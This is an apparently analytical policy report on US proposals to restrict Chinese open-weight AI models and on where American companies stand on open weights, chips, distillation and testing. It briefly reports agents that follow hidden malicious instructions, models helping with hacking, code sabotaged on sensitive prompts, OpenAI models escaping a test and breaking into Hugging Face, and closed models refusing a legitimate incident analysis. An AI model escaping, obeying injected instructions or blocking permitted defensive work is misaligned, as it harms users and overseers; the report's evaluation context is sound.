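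The main binding step was a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order dates from 24 July, although DHS published it only on 20 October. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not apply to national security systems. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of overstretching national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The governors of Texas, New York and Virginia had already barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025.

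Members of Congress want wider bans on government use. MarketBeat's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* describes a proposal from June 2025, and Zhou describes two from 2026. In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended going further.

| Measure | Who could not use the models | Models covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order | Federal civilian agencies | DeepSeek's, and products developed with them | Issued July 2026 |
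| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies, with exceptions such as research | Chinese AI systems | Introduced June 2025 |
| China FIREWALL Act | The federal government | Those of "foreign entities of concern", and software that relies on them | Introduced October 2026 |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Defense Department | Those of ten named Chinese companies and others, and derivatives | Proposed in 2026 |
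| House chairmen's report | Federal agencies, their contractors and high-risk infrastructure | All Chinese-developed models | Recommended November 2026 |

### How much Americans use the models, and what they save

The House report followed a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. Airbnb had attracted attention when its chief executive said it was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one customised Qwen model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with Airbnb's guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a Moonshot model.

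DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models in what it called a "non-trivial" way, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But the company counted any family that cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation, so all 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000. The number is better evidence of free experimentation by DoorDash's engineers than of heavy dependence on China.

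Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. These figures are global, and many downloads never become part of a product, so they don't measure how widely US products use Chinese models. Spending records don't measure this either, because a company can use the weights without paying anyone in China. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer.

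*Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security that the Chinese news site Huxiu published in translation, found Chinese models on platforms such as OpenRouter for as little as one-seventeenth the price of comparable American ones. At that ratio, a company could cut a $1 million annual bill to about $59,000, though it would save less if the cheaper model needed more attempts or more checking by staff.

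A company that had to give up Chinese models could switch to American open-weight ones, but it had few good choices in 2026. In the ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo, released 11 days after the House report, narrowed the gap without closing it.

### The reasons for a ban

Officials' main public complaint is theft through distillation. In Kimi K3's case, they said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. Because of the June export order, Fable 5 was available for only about 18 of the 37 days between its release and K3's launch. The researcher Nathan Lambert concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher", according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. His conclusion does not rule out distillation from older models.

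The evidence of security flaws is stronger. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, which found significant weaknesses. In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, AI agents running on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. One DeepSeek model also complied with every CAISI request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all.

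These two findings support different measures. A model that follows an attacker's hidden instructions endangers the company using it, which is a good reason to keep it out of a power grid's control room. But barring Airbnb from using a model that helps with scams would not protect the public from scammers, who could still use it themselves.

The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with a severe vulnerability when a prompt mentioned a subject that Beijing considers sensitive. For example, if 20% of programs normally had such a flaw, up to 30% would have one after such a prompt. The cause could be sabotage or an accidental effect of political training, and the increase alone is not enough to tell which.

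CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested, and later Chinese models have followed Beijing's line more closely. Running a model on American servers keeps a company's data away from China but does not remove this political bias. The bias matters a good deal in a search engine or a history lesson but very little when DoorDash takes inventory, so it supports limits on particular uses better than a general ban.

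The committee chairmen worry most about dependence on Chinese models. In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid for a $5 billion programme to remove. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies expects companies and utilities to ignore security again to cut costs.

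The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could move most other uses almost immediately. Beijing also cannot disable weights that an American company already holds, though it could withhold newer versions, which would hurt a company that had built its product around the model. The chairmen argue more convincingly that developers can rename and adapt a model until buyers no longer know where it came from. The public learned that Anysphere had used a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified it.

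### The legal tools

The Entity List restricts exports to a company but does not forbid Americans to download what the company publishes. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025 under the name Zhipu, yet the American programming platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models. This suggests that a listing does not effectively cut off American access, contrary to Axios's description. A listing might still deter cautious companies, because they could need a licence to send the developer technical information.

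The Commerce Department's programme for securing information and communications technology fits the purpose better. Officials could use it to forbid American companies to host Chinese models or send queries to Chinese APIs. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* gives two precedents. In 2024 the department banned products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, regardless of how well they worked, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In 2025 it banned a category of technology for internet-connected cars from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Officials writing a rule of the second kind could use CAISI's test results to decide which models and uses to prohibit.

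The president could also declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is also the legal basis for the supply-chain programme. But that law does not let the president block imports of "information or informational materials", and federal judges relied on this exception when they halted restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A company could argue that the exception also covers freely published weights, though weights are a less obvious case than videos.

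### Whom a ban would stop

**Companies that use the models.** A ban on commercial use would stop Airbnb and DoorDash, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect. It would be much less likely to stop a small start-up running a renamed derivative of a Chinese model on its own server. The House committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers can check. The list would help companies that want to comply but don't know which models their suppliers use, though a dishonest supplier could leave a model off.

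Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, is an American company, so the US government could order it to remove Chinese ones. Most students, hobbyists and ordinary businesses, and many researchers, would then stop downloading them. People who already had copies would keep them and could pass them on. New users could go to a site abroad, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

**Cloud providers.** A ban on hosting would stop customers from using Kimi K3 as a ready-made service from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It would be less effective against a customer who rents bare chips and loads the weights without telling the provider. K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 12 Nvidia H200s, at 141 gigabytes each, so this customer would probably rent two servers of eight chips. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, that costs about $770 to $1,540 a day. A criminal group could afford that, and could rent from a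 provider outside the United States.

The liability order the White House considered would leave cloud companies to decide whether to offer Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft says in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Under the order, it would have to start testing them, accept the risk of liability or drop them. Small providers could seldom afford to do the testing or accept the risk.

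**Federal contractors.** The government can enforce a ban most easily on its own suppliers, because it can demand a declaration and refuse to pay. The China FIREWALL Act would prevent Anysphere from selling agencies a product that relied on a covered Moonshot model. Companies without federal customers could keep using Chinese models, but a supplier that did not want to maintain two versions of its product might drop those models for all customers. The current DHS order is narrower, covering DeepSeek but leaving agencies free to use Qwen or Kimi. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that DeepSeek will be hard to trace inside other companies' products.

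### Whether attackers would notice

The AI reporter Tony Peng objects that a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", while criminals abroad would download the weights anyway. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes an incident in July that showed what lawful users could lose. After OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, the company asked closed American models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the request because it contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

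The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker who breached South Korean banks in September and October used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A US ban on business use would also have done little to protect those banks, because the attacker already had the tool.

MacCarthy replies to Peng that people who want a prohibited model still have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's servers, and that a US ban can reach both. He compares such a ban to laws against guns and child pornography, which governments enforce even though some people break them. His argument supports his proposed ban on models that fail safety tests, not a ban on Chinese models as such.

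His answer is right about casual offenders. Someone who has to find a foreign host, rent 16 chips under a false name and set up the software is less likely to bother than someone who can open an account in five minutes. But his answer overstates how much attackers need American companies, since they can use hosts and clouds elsewhere. It also applies better to K3 than to small models, which fit on a single graphics card. A ban might therefore make the largest models harder to misuse for a while, but it would burden lawful users immediately.

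### Developers outside US jurisdiction

If Moonshot ignored a US testing law, an American court would have few of its assets to seize. The voluntary federal review has even less effect because it depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios in August that "China doesn't care about that."

Since officials can test published weights without the developer's help, *Red Lines* recommends that the Commerce Department publish an assessment within 72 hours of every major release. CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of K3 seven days after its launch. Politics also affects how quickly results come out. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week, but the government then held the results for months. Its author thinks $60 million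 a year would pay for regular testing.

Washington could offer foreign developers access to the American market in return for their cooperation before release. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes admitting any model, Chinese or American, that passes tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and withdrawing it if later tests find a flaw. China would have little basis for objecting to the principle, since it already screens foreign and domestic models before companies can offer them to the Chinese public.

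The threat of exclusion from the US market is weaker against open-weight developers than against companies that sell their models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen without paying for it, so if Airbnb stopped, Alibaba would lose influence and possible future customers but no fees. The threat will grow if Chinese developers charge more of their American users, as Moonshot has begun to do through K3's licence.

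The same article suggests that companies with complaints about stolen technology go to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers physical articles, not data sent electronically, so the commission probably could not stop people from downloading a model.

### Chinese release rules and talks with Beijing

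China's own rules could restrain Chinese developers in ways US law cannot, but they focus on content. Before offering a model to the Chinese public, a developer must show the Cyberspace Administration of China that the model meets strict content controls. That check does little to establish whether the model can, for example, break into a hospital's network.

Beijing has also encouraged open release. The State Council, China's cabinet, called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Z.AI's product director, Zixuan Li, told an interviewer in 2025 that his company needed to be open for people to use its models. In July 2026, however, Uren cited reports that the government was considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. He expects Beijing to become less comfortable with open release as the models get better at hacking. Moonshot, the country's leading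 open-weight developer, still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. If Beijing did stop such releases, American companies would lose access to new Chinese models even without a US ban, though they could keep using the old ones.

The two governments planned to begin talks on AI safety in September. MacCarthy thinks they could agree on narrow technical matters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, because their police already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* goes further and suggests a neutral international agency whose test results both governments would accept. That would solve the problem of jurisdiction, but each side would have to let outsiders examine its best models before release. When China's commerce ministry protested against the DeepSeek order in October, it also urged Washington to make good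 use of the AI dialogue.

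## Where companies and coalitions stand on each measure

American technology companies publicly took sides in response to reports in July 2026 that officials might ban Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds signed a letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign it, but published its own proposals.

### The letter of 24 July

Nvidia and Microsoft led the 25 companies and organisations that first published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The other original signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared it in his first ever post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*).

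OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter at first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That was only roughly true, since Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service and Meta had just released the closed Muse Spark 1.1.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The final text differs from the original only in its hyphens, so they did not win any changes before signing. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270. The later signatories include Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX. Of the three companies that House committees were investigating over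 Chinese models, DoorDash signed, but Airbnb and Anysphere did not.

The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers wider access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They also want it to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibition.

The letter takes no position on chip exports, capability thresholds or mandatory testing, and it does not mention China. The signatories praise rigorous evaluation without saying who should have to do it. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would make it hard to justify a rule before the first serious incident. A company could favour chip controls and federal testing and still sign, so a signature is good evidence only that a company opposes broad restrictions on open weights.

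On 27 July Nvidia followed up with the Open Secure AI Alliance, which asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its founding members include SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei published Anthropic's answer the same day. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would not address his main concerns. He asked for three other measures:

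- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and other ways around the rules.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation.
- Developers should have to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He rejected their claims about safety because he thinks open weights could just as easily make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders.

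Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had declined to sign, and as increasingly isolated in Washington. The Pentagon had blacklisted it in February after a dispute over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But others in the industry shared its wider worries. On 28 July, employees of several AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

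### Start-ups, investors and safety groups

The new Little Tech Association brought together nearly 200 start-ups and other companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. In letters to President Trump and senior officials, it asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese models. One member, Suhail Doshi, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" under a ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. He is probably exaggerating, since many could switch to other open models, but they would lose access to the strongest ones.

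Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) objects to a wider range of rules. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, by its policy chiefs Perault and McCune (2025), argues that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI, not model development. The firm also says that many proposed disclosure requirements would overwhelm start-ups while doing little for users. a16z and Y Combinator back the American Innovators Network, another original signatory of the July letter.

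Safety advocates mostly focus on testing. Besides Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), they include Encode and the Secure AI Project, which support state testing laws. The conservative group Humans First also urged Trump to have the most powerful models tested before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

The table compares these positions. "As in letter" means the organisation endorsed the July letter's position by signing it. "Not in letter" means the letter does not cover the point, though a signatory may have taken a position elsewhere.

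| Organisation | Chips for China | Distillation | Thresholds | Testing | Limits on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Favours licensed sales | As in letter: act only against unlawful extraction | Not in letter | Signed the September accord on voluntary audits | As in letter: against premature restrictions |
| Microsoft | Backed a bill to put American buyers first | As in letter | Not in letter | Gives the government early access | As in letter |
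| Meta | Not in letter | As in letter | Not in letter | Signed the accord | As in letter |
| Google | Supports "balanced" controls | As in letter | Not in letter | Signed the accord; gives early access; opposes the Massachusetts reviews | As in letter |
| OpenAI | Would keep advanced chips from China | As in letter; has warned officials about it | The most capable models | Federal testing and independent audits | As in letter, within a national framework |
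| Anthropic | No sales of powerful chips | Deter industrial-scale operations | "Sufficiently capable" models | Mandatory before release | No ban; let tests decide |
| Start-ups and investors | Not in letter | As in letter | Andreessen Horowitz: regulate uses, not models | Andreessen Horowitz: against many disclosure rules | As in letter; Little Tech Association: targeted safeguards |
| Hugging Face, Mozilla, Linux Foundation | Not in letter | As in letter | Not in letter | As in letter: more evaluation, with no stated duty | As in letter |
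| Safety advocates | ARI: supports controls | Unstated | ARI: compute and spending now, capability later | Mandatory and independent | Unstated |

### What each side sells

Companies' positions on open weights follow their sources of income fairly closely, as Axios observed. Nvidia gains from every additional model, open or closed, because training and running it takes chips. Microsoft rents out computers that customers use to run open models, but it also owns a large stake in OpenAI. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can give a model away and keep its main source of income. Google sells access to Gemini, publishes the smaller Gemma models with open weights and rents out computing power, so it can profit from both open and closed models.

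OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose from open-weight models. Both mainly sell access to closed models, and a free model that is almost as good puts pressure on their prices. Both were also preparing to go public that summer. Anthropic is more exposed because it has no open-weight model of its own, while OpenAI has gpt-oss.

Start-ups want cheap models to build on, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own shares in many of those start-ups. Hugging Face hosts the files that a release rule would restrict. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit, but large technology companies pay much of its budget through membership fees. Mozilla has a less direct stake, but would rather not depend on a few large AI suppliers for its products.

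These interests are a reason to check a company's factual claims, but they don't show that the claims are false. They also don't predict some positions. For example, OpenAI signed a letter warning against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", even though it is one of those providers.

### Signatories who disagree about chips

Huang wants to sell chips to China under licence. Microsoft, which joined him in the July letter, supported the GAIN AI Act in 2025, while Nvidia lobbied against it. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft buys them in very large numbers.

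OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the United States should keep advanced chips from China while making them easier for friendly countries to buy. This puts OpenAI closer to Anthropic than to Nvidia on chips for China. Google supported balanced controls in its submission that month, but complained that the Biden administration's framework put too much of the burden on American cloud companies. The July letter would probably have lost several of its largest signatories if its organisers had included Huang's view of exports.

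### OpenAI's warnings and its signature

Shortly before the letter appeared, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. OpenAI had signed the letter by 25 July, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

The two actions are compatible. Before OpenAI signed the letter, a company spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models were "not an argument against openness" but did show the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. The letter does not rule out such a framework. Its signatories also accept action against unlawful extraction from closed models, which covers OpenAI's complaint about distillation.

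OpenAI therefore gave up little by signing, and it avoided the criticism that Anthropic received for not signing. Its own policy remained vague. OpenAI says it supports open source within a national framework, but Axios noted that it had not explained how that would work. This leaves unclear whether OpenAI would want the government to be able to stop an American developer from releasing a strong open-weight model.

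### The Massachusetts bills

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree more openly about state laws. In April 2026 they backed opposing bills in Illinois on what should happen when AI causes a catastrophe, as Munis (2026) reported. In July they endorsed different proposals in Massachusetts. The proposal Anthropic endorsed required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI's had none of these requirements.

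The state Senate then passed a stricter version as part of an economic development bill. It would require leading developers to have their frontier models independently reviewed for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Encode and the Secure AI Project support it, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

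OpenAI prefers the Illinois law, under which an outside auditor checks once a year whether a company is following its own safety rules and making the required disclosures. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared that audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts Senate's reviews to taking the engine apart. He has a point that the reviews would take more work, but they are meant to find out whether a model is dangerous, which an audit of a company's compliance can't show.

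Money is unlikely to be the real obstacle. At the earlier estimate of about $1 million for two months of expert testing, three reviews a year would cost about $3 million per model, a small expense for either company. OpenAI objects that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. But as Ryan describes the bill, the reviews happen on a set schedule and do not give the state a veto, so it is not obvious why a release would have to wait.

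More generally, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should pass matching laws on disclosure, incident reports and audits, and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. CAISI would be central to the federal testing. This division of labour is sensible if Congress creates such a testing system. Until it does, opposing the Massachusetts reviews leaves most testing to the companies and to voluntary agreements.

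The reviews may never become law. The Massachusetts House version of the bill, which passed 148 to 2, has no rules on frontier AI, and six negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two texts since 30 July. If they don't finish by 5 January 2027, the bill dies (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

### The charge of regulatory capture

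David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration on AI, warns that greater scrutiny of open-weight models could lead to regulatory capture, in which all or part of an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. He says the scrutiny could make it harder for competitors to release such models, and he has accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Fortune (2024) reported, when JD Vance was Trump's running mate, that Vance had warned that year that the heads of big technology companies wanted regulations that would entrench them.

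One way to test the charge is to ask who would pay for each rule and who would gain.

| Rule | Who bears most of the direct cost | Who gains commercially |
|---|---|---|
| State laws and the July FRONTIER Act, above 10^26 FLOP | The largest developers, including Anthropic | Developers below the line, including most open-weight ones |
| Tests for all sufficiently capable models | Every developer near the frontier | Closed developers, if they can pass by adding filters |
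| Chip limits | Nvidia, AMD and Chinese developers | American developers |
| Action on distillation | Developers that copy closed models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
| Ban on Chinese models | American start-ups and other users | Closed developers and American open-weight ones |

The rules with compute thresholds don't fit well with the charge that Anthropic wants to burden its open-weight rivals. Kimi K3 and the other leading open-weight models whose training compute outsiders can estimate very probably fall below 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic would have the heaviest duties. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it covers only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

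Critics have a better case against Anthropic's own proposal, because its capability threshold would cover strong open-weight models regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. If full testing costs about $2 million, including an attempt to make the model as dangerous as possible, it would add a little over 1 per cent to a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which might cost $140 million. If Moonshot used 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP for K3, its final run would have cost about $27 million at the same price per FLOP, and testing would add roughly 7 per cent. The burden is proportionally heavier, but it would not stop a company able to train such a model.

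The result of the test could matter far more than its price. A closed developer whose model shows dangerous hacking skills can add filters and keep selling access, while an open-weight developer may have to withhold the weights. There is a good safety reason for the difference, but closed companies would still gain from it.

Amodei answers that testing should exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. London law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) calls this a genuine attempt to meet the objection and "the right structure". It adds that AI labs should not set the thresholds alone.

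A start-up would lose the exemption just as it became strong enough to threaten Anthropic's sales. Amodei could reply that its model would also become dangerous at that point, but that is true only if the threshold measures danger. If the threshold were based on hacking and biology tests, a start-up could build an excellent open model for legal work and remain exempt. A threshold based on a general index of ability would cover that model too, which would make the charge of regulatory capture much more convincing.

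Anthropic's opposition to a ban also counts in its favour, because a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, as Amodei acknowledges. "It's great for Anthropic," Doshi said of the possible ban. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic gave up little by opposing it, because chip limits and action on distillation would hold back the same Chinese competitors. Anthropic's position on the ban is consistent with either principle or self-interest. Its support for the Massachusetts reviews is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would have to undergo them itself.

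Critics have also called Anthropic's complaint about distillation hypocritical, because the company paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. Mishcon de Reya says the AI industry should better explain why others need permission to use its outputs when it used other people's work without permission. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect whether distillation weakens chip controls.

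Suspicion of the big developers grew in September, when Amodei called for a slower pace of development and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Four paying subscribers to AI services then filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI later paused training its most capable models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Those steps cost it potential sales, which makes it harder to dismiss its safety concerns as a pretext.

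The letter's organisers could influence regulation for their own benefit too. Nvidia would lose sales under stricter chip limits, and cloud companies could lose customers if the government restricted open models. An official who simply adopted their position would also be serving one part of the industry.

### How the sides have changed since SB 1047

In 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed California's SB 1047, and Hugging Face and Mozilla objected to its possible effect on open models. The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode. Elon Musk also supported it.

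Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, then told Governor Newsom that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

Much of the dispute was about open weights. The bill originally required developers to be able to shut down their models, which they cannot do with copies on other people's computers. Legislators narrowed this requirement to copies under the developer's control, but many open-source developers still feared liability for what others did with their models.

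Meta, the investors and the open-source groups were still defending open weights in 2026. Microsoft had also declared its support for open-source models in November 2024, in *AI for startups* (2024), a joint statement with Andreessen Horowitz. Musk's position is less clear, because he had backed SB 1047 but SpaceX signed the July letter and SpaceXAI joined Nvidia's alliance.

OpenAI changed its approach most. In 2024 it argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI and the states should not. By July 2026 Lehane was praising the laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard. Those laws are milder than SB 1047, so OpenAI changed its approach partly because legislators had come closer to its position.

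According to AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*, Anthropic went from cautious approval of SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53 in 2025, while two industry groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress, opposed SB 53. Anthropic went further in supporting the Massachusetts reviews.

### Campaign money and lobbying

The legal website Terms.Law (2026) said the two labs' investment in state politics includes "dueling super PAC networks" that spend on the scale of statewide races. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money directly to candidates.

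The largest of the AI groups, Leading the Future, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers are Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. It wants one national framework rather than a patchwork of state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helped found the group and also leads ARI. The two organisations are separate, and ARI's proposed thresholds differ from Anthropic's, but the connection is relevant to judging how independent ARI is. Meta had committed $65 million by February to its own groups, mainly for state elections.

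Leading the Future's 2025 total was more than six times Anthropic's donation, but this comparison is of little use for open weights because both groups campaign mainly on whether states should regulate AI at all. Lobbying reports aren't much more useful. Companies have to disclose their total federal lobbying spending each quarter and list the issues they raised, but they don't have to divide the total among those issues. Nvidia's filings, for example, don't show how much it spent on chip exports and how much on open weights.
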